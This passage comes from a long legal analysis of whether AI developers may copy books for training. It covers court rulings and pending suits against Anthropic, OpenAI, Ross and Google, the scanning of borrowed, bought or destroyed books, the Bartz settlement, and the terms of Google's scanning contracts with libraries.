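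The Office thought that knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use but should not decide the case by itself. Alsup was harsher about piracy. Sag would consider lawful access only in appropriate circumstances, as part of the market factor.

On any of these views, a library loan is better than a pirate site. But the Office also rejected the analogy between AI training and human learning. It said that a student cannot rely on fair use to copy every book in a library for their own education, and has to buy or borrow the books instead. A developer that scans a whole library copies the books in the same way, although it does so to train a model and the student would do so to read them.

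The Office also took dilution and lost licensing seriously. It thought unlicensed copying would weigh against developers where they can license works for training, or soon will be able to.

### The appeal in Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a ruling against the startup Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained its legal search engine on memos that drew on Westlaw's editorial summaries, known as headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) reports that the three judges held the headnotes copyrightable. The alliance, which represents authors who favour wide access to their work, thinks the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a statement when there are very few ways to express its idea.

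According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the question on appeal was whether fair use protects internal copying to train a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs". Non-infringing output was central to Alsup's ruling in Anthropic's favour, but Ross lost despite it, so it cannot be sufficient in every case.

The two companies' products were very different, though. Before the hearing, Jahner noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) that Ross's AI did not generate text, that legal summaries are not very creative, and that Ross competed directly with Westlaw. The judges regarded the appeal as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

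Alsup had distinguished the trial ruling in Ross for similar reasons in 2025, while the appeal was pending. He preferred *White v. West*, a New York decision that he described as finding fair use on facts much like those of an AI tool that writes new legal text. But that case was about databases of lawyers' briefs that other lawyers could search, so it is closer to Google Books than to Claude.

The ruling in Ross is probably most dangerous to developers who train on scanned books when their product does the same job as the book. A tax assistant trained on a tax manual might well replace the manual, whereas a general chatbot does not replace a novel for someone who wants to read it.

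### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next major ruling is likely to come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. He is hearing about a dozen suits together, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs filed for summary judgment on 4 September (Authors Guild, 2026). *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled as of 11 November.

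OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them. OpenAI quoted 20 of the outside briefs in its favour, including one from the U.S. government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Publishers in the cases claim rights in 10.8 million works. The American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries supported the developers, and the Association of American Publishers supported the plaintiffs.

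The 2015 ruling on Google Books binds Judge Stein, who is hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI, and it helps OpenAI on one point, the amount copied. Google had copied millions of books in full, but the court gave more weight to how much of the text the public could see. Judge Alsup relied on that part of the ruling when he held that Anthropic's training copies were fair use.

The Google Books ruling helps OpenAI less on the purpose of the copying. Google's search gave people information about books, such as which ones contained a phrase, while a language model writes text that people may read instead of a book. The Copyright Alliance therefore argues that the ruling is distinguishable. It also argues that the Supreme Court's 2023 Warhol decision has undermined the older fair use decisions that developers rely on. The Google Books ruling also gives Stein very little guidance on dilution,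 because a search index does not produce new books.

Licensing may matter more to courts in New York than it did to Alsup. In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees against the copier because publishers already had a workable way to collect them. The Copyright Alliance argues that robust markets for training licences now exist, and its examples include a deal Princeton University Press made in August 2026.

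Sag answers that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. He adds that licences bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, do not prove that a wider market exists, and that nobody can license content at the scale of the internet. This last point is weaker for books than for web pages, because most recent books have an identifiable publisher, but a developer that wants millions of older titles would find many whose owners nobody can trace. Whether lost fees count at all depends partly on the first factor, since the cases against counting them concern transformative uses and the copying in *Texaco* was not transformative.

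A ruling from Stein would mostly settle the training question, and only for his court. OpenAI did not borrow and scan library books, so he does not need to decide whether a developer may do so.

### Whether a developer may borrow, scan, return and train

Anthropic itself raised this possibility when defending its pirated copies. It argued that it would not necessarily have had to pay the authors for a copy of their books, because it could have borrowed them for free from a willing library, as Google did, or bought them second-hand. Alsup replied that Anthropic "did not do those things" and had stolen the books instead. He neither rejected the idea of borrowing nor said whether it would have been lawful, and he had no reason to examine it closely.

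Other passages in the order mildly favor someone who scans borrowed books. The judge contrasted Anthropic's pirated library with the Google cases, where "libraries of authorized copies already had been assembled". He also described the pirated books as ones Anthropic could have "purchased or otherwise accessed lawfully".

**The case for borrowing.** A developer that borrows a book starts from a lawful copy, because a library may lend its books without the author's consent. The developer does not owe the author a sale, since people who borrow a book do not pay for it. Buying second-hand, which Alsup accepted, does not earn the author any money either, because the author is paid only for the first sale.

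A borrower could also argue that its scan is a step toward training. In two cases about video games, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, the Ninth Circuit allowed companies to copy software because they needed the copies to work out how it functioned. Alsup read these cases as giving companies wide latitude to make intermediate copies, but not in how they get their first copy. He noted that the copier in *Sega* had bought the game cartridges. The borrower's first copy is the library's paper book, which it holds with permission, so the scan would be an intermediate copy. If training is fair, the scan should be too.

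A developer that scans borrowed library books cannot use the argument that won for Anthropic's purchased books, that each scan replaced a paper copy. The library gets its book back and the developer keeps a scan, so there is one more complete copy than before. *Texaco* also weighs against the developer, because the company had paid for its journals and the court still held that its extra copies infringed.

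The borrower would be in most trouble if it kept a general library, as Anthropic did. Alsup approved that library only for books that Anthropic had bought and was therefore entitled to keep. A borrower's right to hold a book for a few weeks is much better than no right, but it does not obviously extend to keeping a permanent file.

Ten developers that each buy a novel and cut it up need ten copies, but ten that borrow it can all use the same one. This makes little difference to an author whose books are plentiful second-hand. For a recent academic title with only a few hundred copies, bulk buying might lead some developers to buy new copies or a licence, and borrowing would remove that pressure.

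Publishers would also argue that the developer should have bought a training licence. They could make the same argument about purchased books, but a court that counts lost licence fees as harm might be less lenient towards a developer that had paid for neither the books nor a licence.

On balance, borrowing looks defensible if the developer scans only books it will train on, keeps the scans secure, and does not let staff read them or build other products from them. This would follow the pattern Alsup saw in the Google cases, with training in place of search.

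A developer that scanned borrowed books would probably win on the scans if it had a sound defence for the training, but no court has ruled on the question. It would still have a weaker defence than a buyer. If a court held that training was not fair use, a developer that had bought and destroyed its books could still rely on the format-change ruling to defend the scans, though not the training. A borrower's scans depend entirely on the training defence, unless it also runs a search service like Google's.

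A library's loan agreement can also forbid training, require the developer to delete the scans or limit which books it may take. A developer that breaks these terms is liable to the library for breach of contract, and the breach would look bad to a judge deciding whether its access was lawful.

### Reusing scans made for search

Google already has scans of the libraries' books and could train on them without borrowing the books again. The 2015 ruling does not settle whether that would be legal. When Google copies a scan from its search index into a training set, it makes a new copy for a new purpose and has to justify that copy separately.

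Google would be in a stronger position than Anthropic was with its pirated books, since the Second Circuit has held that Google made its scans lawfully. A court that followed Alsup in treating training as fair use would have little to object to. Google would not need the format-change argument, because search already justifies the scans.

The Second Circuit approved Google's scanning because the service showed only short snippets, blocked some pages and protected the scans against theft. A model that recited long passages would undo those restrictions. Later training probably would not make the original scanning unlawful, since the search service would still work as the court approved. But Google could not cite the ruling as permission for the training.

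Google's contracts with the libraries also limit how it may use the scans. Clause 4.5.1 of its 2005 agreement with the University of Michigan allows Google to use its own scans "as part of the Services", which the agreement defines as search services. The parties amended the agreement in 2009, but that was still thirteen years before ChatGPT appeared, and neither would have had chatbots in mind.

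Google could argue that AI answers are now a normal part of search, and that training the model behind them is part of running the service. The argument is plausible for a model that only helps people search books, but much weaker for a general model that Google sells to businesses and builds into its email and word processing software.

Michigan could enforce the clause, but an author or publisher who did not sign the contract could not ordinarily sue for breach of it, and a breach would not in itself be copyright infringement. The contract might still matter in a copyright suit. The Second Circuit took the libraries' contractual promises into account when it found that their scans did not put authors at undue risk, and a publisher could ask a court to take Google's promises equally seriously.

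### The publishers' suit over Gemini

Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier, the novelist Scott Turow and Turow's company sued Google in federal court in Manhattan on 10 July 2026, though the date is sometimes given as 14 July, when some press reports appeared. Hachette and Cengage had already tried to join an older class action against Google in California. In January, Google told the judge in that case that they could file their own suit but should not "hijack" the existing one, according to Law360's *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. In May, the same three publishers and Turow had filed a similar suit against Meta with Macmillan and McGraw Hill, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

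*Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Google trained Gemini, its family of AI models, on books and journal articles from three of its own services: Google Books; the Play Books shop, which sells e-books for publishers; and Google Scholar, which searches academic articles. It also alleges that Google used text scraped from the web, including from pirate sites. The plaintiffs bring separate claims for copying from Google's services, copying from the web, training, and removing copyright notices.

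Much of the complaint addresses gaps that defeated earlier plaintiffs. The authors in *Bartz* had not alleged infringing output, so the publishers quote a Gemini passage that closely matches a section of Gregory Mankiw's economics textbook and describe a nearly 23,000-word sequel to Turow's *Presumed Innocent*. The authors in *Kadrey* had offered little evidence of dilution, so the publishers say that Gemini can write a 100-page murder mystery in 20 minutes for 39 cents. They also cite a 2026 study that classified about three-quarters of the titles in one category of self-help books on Amazon as likely AI-written. The study is some evidence about the market but little about Google's role in it, because any company's model could have written the books.

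The complaint quotes internal Google documents that are damaging if quoted fairly. In one, staff warned that using publishers' books from Play Books for AI was "highly problematic for Google" and could bring fines of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. According to others, training only on public domain books had lowered the model's scores on several tests. Gemini's lead engineer allegedly explained the lack of licences by saying that "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess".

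Whether the suit reaches library scans is less clear:

- The proposed class includes owners of books that Google copied "from Google Books and other Google services", which is broad enough to include scans of library books. The plaintiffs also say that Google began to build Google Books without their permission, and that the 2015 ruling did not extend to AI training. Those points only make sense for library scans.
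- The documents about legal risk concern Play Books, for which publishers supplied the files. The plaintiffs also complain at length that Google misused works that publishers and authors had provided for limited purposes. They mention Google's library partners only briefly.
- The class covers only books with an ISBN, the standard book number that publishers began to use around 1970, and only if the owner registered the copyright in time. Most of the older books in a research library would fall outside it.

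Google's defence depends partly on where its training copies came from. If Google trained on files supplied by publishers, the court will probably have to consider what the publishers agreed to when they supplied them. If it trained on library scans, there is no agreement with the copyright owner to interpret, and the court would have to decide whether a scan made lawfully for search may also be used to train a model.

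In 2015 the Second Circuit ruled on the service at issue and did not forbid other uses. The publishers therefore overstate the ruling a little when they describe it as permission for a searchable index "and nothing else", but they are right that Google cannot rely on it alone to justify AI training.

Google had not commented when The Next Web published *Publishers sue Google over Gemini AI training*, and no court had ruled on the claims by 17 July, according to *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* (Southern, 2026). The claims are therefore allegations, even the claim that Google trained on books from Google Books. Because the publishers sued in Manhattan, the trial judge will have to follow the Google Books ruling, as Stein must in the OpenAI cases.

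## What may be done with the paper books after scanning

After scanning a book, a developer might return it, keep it, resell it, donate it or destroy it. Copyright law leaves the owner of a book almost free to choose, but the choice can strengthen or weaken the owner's legal defence for scanning it.

### Returning a borrowed book

A borrower has to give the book back, and Google's contract with Michigan covered the return and repair of the books it scanned. Returning them did not weaken Google's copyright defence, because the Second Circuit looked at what Google did with the scans.

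The library has more choices because it owns the paper books. Librarians regularly "weed" their collections, discarding old, damaged or little-used books to make room. Bruggeman (2026), in *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions of books. Should you care?*, recalls an extreme case from Nicholson Baker's *Double Fold*, in which the San Francisco Public Library sent a few hundred thousand books to a landfill after administrators found that its new building was too small. A library could let a developer cut up books it was about to discard, but it would then be giving them away, and the developer would be in much the same position as a buyer.

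The same copy can therefore follow both routes. A university might lend it to Google, get it back, remove it from the collection ten years later and sell it to a dealer who fills bulk orders. The Amazon worker whom 404 Media interviewed had seen books at the Las Vegas warehouse that looked like library discards.

### Keeping, reselling, donating or destroying a purchased book

Under the first-sale rule, the buyer of a book may resell it, give it away or destroy it without asking the author. No copyright rule stops the buyer from keeping it. Each choice affects the legal defence of the scan differently.

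A buyer who destroys the paper book after scanning it can rely on all of Judge Alsup's format-change reasoning, because the file replaces the book, while a buyer who keeps the paper has to justify the scan by its purpose. Keeping the books also takes a lot of room. Brown reports in *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* that Chuck Roberts, who owns the second-hand dealer Wonder Book, estimated that a million books would stretch for close to twenty miles.

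Reselling or donating requires a book that is still whole, so the developer has to decide before scanning. Unlike keeping the book, reselling or donating it also makes the scan harder to justify. Alsup reasoned that Anthropic was entitled to a paper copy of each book and had kept a digital one instead. On that view, the right to hold the file comes from having bought the paper book. If the company then sells or gives away that book, it is hard to see how the file still counts as a replacement.

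This doesn't make donation unlawful, since the developer can still rely on the purpose of the scan, as Google did. Buying, scanning and donating a book has much the same result as borrowing it: the library has the paper copy and the company has a scan. If training on scans of borrowed books is fair, a court would have little reason to be harsher on a developer that bought the book and then gave it to a library.

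Reselling the books after scanning looks a little worse for a developer's fair use defense. A developer that buys a novel for $8, scans it and sells it for $7 has paid a dollar for a permanent copy. Ten developers could pass the same book along this way and end up with ten scans of it. The market factor requires a court to ask what would happen if everyone did this.

### Counting the copies of 1,000 books

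Suppose a developer wants to scan 1,000 copyrighted books. The table counts complete copies that a person could read, not backups or training copies. Before the project starts there are 1,000 readable copies, all on paper. The borrowed row assumes Michigan's terms, under which the library also gets a scan. That was the usual arrangement, according to Asterisk's *The Internet promised easy access to every book ever written*.

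| What happens to the paper | Paper books | Scans | Who holds what | What courts have approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed and returned | 1,000 | 2,000 | Library: paper and scans. Developer: scans | Approved on appeal for search with short snippets. Untested for AI training |
| Bought and destroyed | 0 | 1,000 | Developer: scans | Approved by one trial judge, for scans kept inside the company |
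| Bought and kept | 1,000 | 1,000 | Developer: both | Untested for AI developers |
| Bought and donated or resold | 1,000 | 1,000 | New owner: paper. Developer: scans | Untested |

The number of copies can't be the whole test, because the route that produces the most copies has the strongest legal authority behind it. Borrowing 1,000 books on Michigan's terms results in 3,000 copies, and a federal appeals court accepted that for search. If a company instead buys 1,000 books and destroys them after scanning, 1,000 copies remain, but only a trial court has accepted that.

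Keeping both the paper and the scan also has some support from the *HathiTrust* ruling, but that case concerned libraries and not developers.

### The rule for backups of computer programs

Congress has dealt with a similar problem for software. Under § 117 of the Copyright Act, the owner of a copy of a computer program may make a backup without permission, but must destroy it if they stop being entitled to possess the program. Under § 117(b), they may transfer the backup only with the original, as part of a transfer of all their rights in the program. So someone who buys a program on a disc and later sells the disc can't keep the backup.

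If the same rule applied to the 1,000 books, the developer could keep both the paper and the scans, but could not donate the paper and keep the scans. Destroying the paper would fit the rule fairly well, since a backup is meant to replace a lost original, although Congress presumably had damaged discs in mind, not deliberate destruction.

Section 117 covers only computer programs, and Alsup did not discuss it. Publishers could argue that Congress let owners copy programs they had bought and chose not to do the same for books. Developers could answer that fair use applies to every kind of work and that § 117 does not limit it.

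The analogy to § 117 probably hurts developers more than it helps them, because that section allows a backup "for archival purposes only", and engineers who search, open and train on a scan are using it for more than that.

### Whether the Bartz ruling rewards destruction

Several writers conclude that Alsup's ruling gives developers a reason to destroy books. SmarterArticles argues that the law "quietly rewards" destruction, and the Norman Mailer Society's *Cutting Up Mailer* (2026) calls the destruction "load-bearing" in the ruling. The librarian Hana Lee Goldin writes in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* (2026) that the fair use argument would have been weaker if Anthropic had kept both the book and the scan.

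The claim is at least partly right, because cutting a book the company owns is already the cheaper way to scan it and also has the legal advantage.

Against this, courts have tolerated extra copies in *Google Books* and *Sony*. Alsup also cited *Texaco*, but it is much weaker support because the oil company lost. The judges' remark about microfilm in that case doesn't help much either, since a company that microfilms its journals to save space presumably throws the journals away. *Texaco* therefore fits the argument for destruction at least as well as the argument against it.

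A developer therefore gains most from not keeping the paper books if it wants a permanent library for its staff, as Anthropic did. If training is fair use, a developer that only trains on its scans loses little by keeping the books.

Anthropic's programme began in 2024, more than a year before the ruling, so the ruling did not cause it. According to an internal document quoted by Brown, the reason was "cost effective conversion". The ruling may have influenced later buyers. Hyland thinks it may be the real reason for the boom in second-hand sales, and Brown says demand spilled over to smaller booksellers in the second half of 2025, just after the ruling. But developers also wanted text written before chatbots, so they would have turned to second-hand books whatever Alsup had decided.

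### The dispute over destroyed books

On 21 July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that the data company ISBNdb was offering to source printed books for AI developers. ISBNdb promoted old books as free of AI-written text. Any book published before 2022 counts as old for that purpose, but many later accounts called the books "rare" instead.

The timing added to the confusion, as a judge had given final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with the authors on 20 July, according to SmarterArticles. On 26 July an account on X posted a summary of the affair. Elon Musk replied the next day, and within 72 hours dozens of outlets had rewritten the story, many of them working from one another. Emanuel Maiberg, who wrote the original article, complained in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that the viral post came from an "engagement farming account" and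 misrepresented the reporting.

Some of the errors are easy to identify:

- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. *Anthropic's Destructive Book Digitization for AI Training* (2026) attributes the $1.5 billion settlement to the destructive scanning. The settlement covered pirated copies, and Alsup had held that the scanning was fair use.
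- Another entry, *AI Companies Destroy Physical Books to Train Language Models* (2026), calls the destruction "legally mandated". No law requires it.
- The summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data*, has a data broker shipping millions of rare books to AI laboratories. ISBNdb had denied two days earlier that it had ever bought, scanned or sold a book for AI training.
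- The Jerusalem Post's *Why AI companies are buying millions of books to destroy them* also says "millions of rare books", and cites 404 Media for it.

The claim that companies are destroying the last surviving copies of books is usually stated only as a possibility. Simon (2026), in *AI Companies Are Pulping Our Humanity*, calls the practice "libricide" and quotes a *Futurism* article saying that a company "could be destroying some of the few remaining copies". Newkey-Burden (2026), in *AI companies are destroying rare books*, bases that headline partly on a London dealer's report of two unusually large enquiries, which are evidence of demand, not of destruction.

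### What the records show about rare books

According to *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models*, a 2025 Ars Technica article, the court records in the Anthropic case confirm that the company had millions of books cut up but do not indicate that any were rare. Brown, a bookseller who dislikes the project, adds that Anthropic's lawyers repeatedly defined "book" as a work with an ISBN. An eighteenth-century volume has no ISBN, so the plan to scan "all the books in the world" would not cover it.

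Booksellers mostly agree. FlowingData quotes one who told 404 Media that the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books*, in Kiowa County Press, reports that a bookseller named Gloss received anonymous orders for obscure titles but for nothing of antique value, and that the stories of rare items going to AI firms remain unverified.

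Maiberg, however, described the tracked shipment that ended at Amazon's building in Las Vegas as rare books, so at least one book considered rare probably did reach a place where workers cut books up. But dealers call a book rare when it is hard to find, and such a book can have many surviving copies. Fast Company Middle East reasonably points out that other companies may not share the limits Anthropic says it observes.

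Goldin complains that no record shows which titles are gone. No public record does, but Alsup found that Anthropic had made its own catalogue of the books it was acquiring. If the company published the list, librarians could check it against their holdings and find out whether any title had become scarce. Until then, outsiders can't test Anthropic's statement that it does not destroy rare or antiquarian books, or the claim that it does.

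Goldin also worries that the only surviving copy of a text could be a file that no outsider can consult. Alsup allowed the scans partly because Anthropic did not show them to anyone outside the company, so a developer that let scholars read its scans would weaken its own legal defence.

### What the different sides want

Brown informally asked bookselling colleagues about selling books for destruction and found that most disliked it but welcomed the money. One estimated that 80 percent of the books they had sold to bulk buyers had been online for 15 or 20 years and were probably headed for a dumpster or a donation. Another refused the orders and took "a massive hit" to their seller rating. Most try to hold back books that are worth more as objects than as text. Books that nobody has reprinted are harder to decide on. One seller could not decide whether to keep an uncommon work on Chicana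 anarchism for a future reader or let at least one AI model learn from it.

Rare Book Monthly's *Who Is Suddenly Buying Large Numbers of Old Books?* (2026) reports that European shops have mostly kept quiet about the trade because of non-disclosure agreements.

Librarians don't all oppose developers either. *Research Library Collections and AI* reports that the Library Copyright Alliance, which speaks for library associations, holds that training on copyrighted works is fair use. Bruggeman thinks the panic ignores how many books libraries already discard, and repeats a suggestion by Melanie Walsh, an information scientist at the University of Washington, that obscure academic books might have more influence inside Claude than on a shelf. The comparison with library discards is fair for common books but weaker for scarce ones, because a librarian usually looks at a book before deciding to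 discard it, while a buyer working from barcodes does not.

Rights holders such as the Copyright Alliance care more about the scan than the paper book. An author earns nothing more if the developer donates the book instead of pulping it.

More than a dozen groups, including the Consumer Federation of America, asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine what they call "hoard-and-destroy" as a competition problem, according to Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026). They argue that a company that scans a book and destroys it raises costs for rivals who need the same text. They do not ask for limits on training. The argument is weak for a paperback with thousands of copies in circulation, but several large buyers could use up the second-hand supply of an academic monograph with a print run of a few hundred. Anthropic has told a court that its scanned dataset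 was available to no other AI company, which helps the groups' case.

*Stop Destroying Books for AI data* (Geonov, 2026) is one person's suggestion on the European Citizens' Initiative Forum, a site where people discuss ideas for EU petitions. It points to the ScanRobot, a machine that scans books without cutting them.

### Ways to avoid destroying books

Musk came closest to offering a donation when he wrote on X that he had asked his SpaceXAI team to preserve rare books in a library and scan them "the hard way". He did not say which library, what counted as rare, or whether outsiders could use the books.

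Developers can also get scanned books from libraries, without buying or cutting up any copies. In June 2025 Harvard released nearly one million scanned books to AI researchers, in 254 languages and some from as early as the 15th century, according to The Star's *AI chatbots need more books* (2025). But these books are in the public domain, so the collection doesn't include the recent titles that developers have been buying. The newsletter Humane Ingenuity describes a proposal for libraries to lead the creation of a larger training set for the public good. According to the proposal, digitized research libraries are already big enough for this, though the libraries would need permission or a fair use defence for books under copyright.

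A developer that keeps cutting up books could first check whether they are rare. The ISBN rule helps because it excludes nearly everything printed before about 1970, but it doesn't protect scarce modern books. Brown believes AI companies bought four books from his shop, including a 1975 checklist of the languages of Irian Jaya and a first edition of a children's book, *Tubby and the Poo-Bah*, which at $150 was the cheapest copy on the AbeBooks marketplace.

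A fuller check might run as follows:

1. When a worker scans the barcode, software looks the title up in WorldCat, a shared catalogue of library holdings around the world, and counts the libraries that own it.
2. The software counts the copies for sale online and notes the lowest price.
3. If either count falls below a set number, the worker puts the book aside.
4. For every other book, the worker looks inside the covers and flicks through the pages for signatures, bookplates and handwritten notes.

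The first two steps add little work because staff already scan each barcode, but they are imperfect because catalogues contain errors and an ISBN can cover several printings. Only the fourth step would catch a volume like the periodical with its editors' notes that Colorado lent to Google, and it takes the most time. At ten seconds a book, checking a million books would take about 2,800 hours.

Scanning the rare books intact would take little labor. If the check set aside 1 percent of a million books, there would be 10,000 to photograph. At 24 pages a minute, a 270-page book takes about eleven minutes, so all 10,000 would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

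The legal risk may put developers off more than the labour. If they keep or donate those 10,000 paper books, they can't argue that each scan replaced a paper copy. Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, ordinarily start at $750 for each infringed work whose owner registered the copyright in time. If the defence fails, damages for 10,000 such works would be at least $7.5 million. A developer that won't take the risk can resell the rare books unscanned and do without 1 percent of the text.

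## What may be done with the scans after training

After training a model, a developer has little reason to delete the scans, because they cost little to store and it will need text to train the next model. Whether it may keep them or pass them on depends largely on how it got the books.

### Keeping scans of purchased books

Under Judge Alsup's 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic may keep its scans of purchased books after training on them. He treated each file "as if the purchased print copy had been placed in the central library", and the buyer of a print book may keep it after reading it.

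The comparison is weaker on the number of readers, since only one person at a time can read a paper book but hundreds of engineers could open the same file at once. Alsup did not discuss this difference, and he did not decide whether copies made for purposes other than training are lawful. An engineer who searches the library therefore has a strong legal position, but one who saves a novel to a laptop to read it may not.

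Alsup added in a footnote that training does not inherently require keeping a book forever. He contrasted it with a plagiarism checker, which has to store old essays to compare new ones with them. He also cited a case about an image search engine that deleted full-size pictures once it had made thumbnails.

A developer that scanned borrowed books cannot justify keeping the files on the ground that it bought the books, so it would need another reason to keep them after training. It might want to train another model, repeat an experiment or find out why a model produced a certain passage. A general hope that the files will be useful later is a much weaker reason.

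Copyright gives authors no exclusive right over the mere possession of a copy, so an author who objects to an old scan has to challenge the copying that produced it or a later copy made from it. But a court may treat long storage as evidence of why a copy was originally made, as Judge Alsup did with Anthropic's pirated copies.

### The settlement over pirated copies

Anthropic and the authors settled the claims over pirated copies before trial for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who had taken over the case from Alsup, signed the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), the sum is the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit.

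The settlement covers 482,460 works, although Anthropic downloaded more than seven million files. It includes only books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Each book also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and a copyright registration made within five years of publication. The owner must have registered before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The settlement excludes Books3, the third pirate collection that Anthropic downloaded. Alsup's order lists *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, by the plaintiff Kirk Wallace Johnson, as downloaded only from Books3, so that book appears to fall outside the settlement.

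Anthropic is paying about $3,000 a work before costs, four times the ordinary statutory minimum of $750. By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works. Writer Beware quotes a calculation by the author Courtney Milan that $3,127 is left for each claimed work after lawyers' fees and expenses. The author and publisher usually split the money equally if their contract is still in force.

By comparison, Anthropic spent less than $50 a book on buying and scanning, according to a rough estimate from its court filings. Pirating a listed book therefore cost it at least 60 times as much.

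The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) divided the $1.5 billion into four instalments, the last due in September 2027, or earlier if Anthropic goes public and raises at least $10 billion. Anthropic did so in November 2026, and the final $450 million is now due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The first payments, about 70 percent of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

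### Which files Anthropic must destroy

Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate collections and any copies derived from them, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms for the authors. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* says that Anthropic must do this within 30 days after final judgment and must certify the destruction in writing. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 19 August.

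Anthropic's duty to destroy pirated files does not extend to scanned copies, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*. The company had five pirated files of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, and it had also bought and scanned the book. It must destroy the pirated files but may keep the scan, even though the text is the same.

One class member asked the court to make Anthropic delete its models, and another asked it to stop the company from training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín overruled both objections because these remedies went beyond the settlement.

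Anthropic also stated that neither collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained models on parts of both. Both can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially.

Destruction may not be finished by the deadline. Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own suits. A company normally has to preserve evidence relevant to a pending case.

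### What the settlement leaves open

Anthropic bought a release from past claims about the listed works, and the release is narrow:

- It covers downloading, scanning, storing and training up to 25 August 2025, and nothing after that date.
- It does not cover anything that Claude writes, whether before or after that date.
- It does not affect books that are missing from the list, even if Anthropic pirated them.
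- It is not a licence to scan books or train on them in future.

The settlement protects Anthropic from claims over making the old scans, but it does not guarantee that the company may keep using them. If Anthropic copied its scan of a listed novel into a new training set in 2026, the author could sue over that copy, and Anthropic would have to rely on fair use again.

The settlement is not completely final either. Law firms that received no share of the fees appealed in August, and so did a class member who objected to the payments and to the exclusion of unregistered books.

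### Limits on the scans that libraries received

Google and the library each keep a scan of a borrowed book. Google may use its scans in its search services, while what the library may do with its scans depends on its contract.

In 2005 Google and the University of Michigan agreed that the university could use its scans on its own website as it chose, within limits. Under clause 4.4.1, Michigan must restrict automated access and admit only people who need the material. It must also make reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from downloading scans for commercial purposes, redistributing them or systematically collecting page images. Michigan would therefore have to try to stop an AI company from harvesting the site with software.

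Clause 4.4.2 allowed Michigan to share its scans with partner research libraries. Each partner first had to sign a contract that was at least as strict as Michigan's and that Google could enforce directly. Since 2009 the partner has had to sign a contract with Google itself.

These limits apply even to books in the public domain, because they come from the contract and not from copyright. In the 2009 amendment, Google and the University of Michigan agreed to relax them in stages for those books:

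- **From May 2009**, Michigan could give the scans to universities and libraries for non-commercial research.
- **From May 2029**, it may give them to anyone who does not run a search or hosting service much like Google's. The recipient still has to sign an agreement with Google and may not pass the scans on, except to people using them for non-commercial education or research.
- **From January 2050**, no restrictions remain. The parties agreed to consider in 2024 whether to end them sooner.

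Google also loses this protection for a public domain book if it goes six months in a row without offering the full text free and does not restore free access after a warning.

The stated purpose of the amendment's restrictions is to protect Google's investment in scanning. That is understandable, but 41 years is a long time to protect a scan of a book that anyone may copy. An AI company might get the scans in 2029, though Google could object that a chatbot with web search is too similar to its own service.

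### When a library has to delete a scan

Clause 2.5.2 of the 2005 agreement can require Michigan to delete a scan because of a dispute between Google and a third party, such as a publisher. If Google decides to stop using the disputed book, it must tell Michigan in writing which book is involved and what the dispute is about. Michigan must then delete its scan if the book is still in print and under copyright.

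Michigan's duty to delete a scan has a three-year limit, which runs from the day Google delivered the scan. If Michigan received a scan of a novel in March 2006 and Google dropped the book in 2008 after a complaint from the publisher, Michigan would have to delete the file. It could keep the file if Google dropped the book in 2010. The wording is not perfectly clear, since the three years could also be the time Michigan has to delete the file.

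Under this clause, Google may keep its own scan in a "dark archive", meaning storage that nobody uses, while the library that lent the book loses its copy. If Google starts using the scan again, it has to send Michigan a replacement.

Google's contract with the Big Ten universities is stricter and has no three-year limit. If a copyright owner asks Google to stop using a book and Google tells the universities, the universities have 48 hours to delete any scan they have received. At first they had few such scans, because Google held the files of copyrighted books in escrow. One of the conditions for releasing those files was "well established case law" that the universities could lawfully hold them. The HathiTrust ruling of 2014 arguably met that condition, at least for search and for access by disabled readers.

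### HathiTrust and AI training

HathiTrust holds its files on the libraries' behalf, so it cannot give a developer more than their contracts with Google allow.

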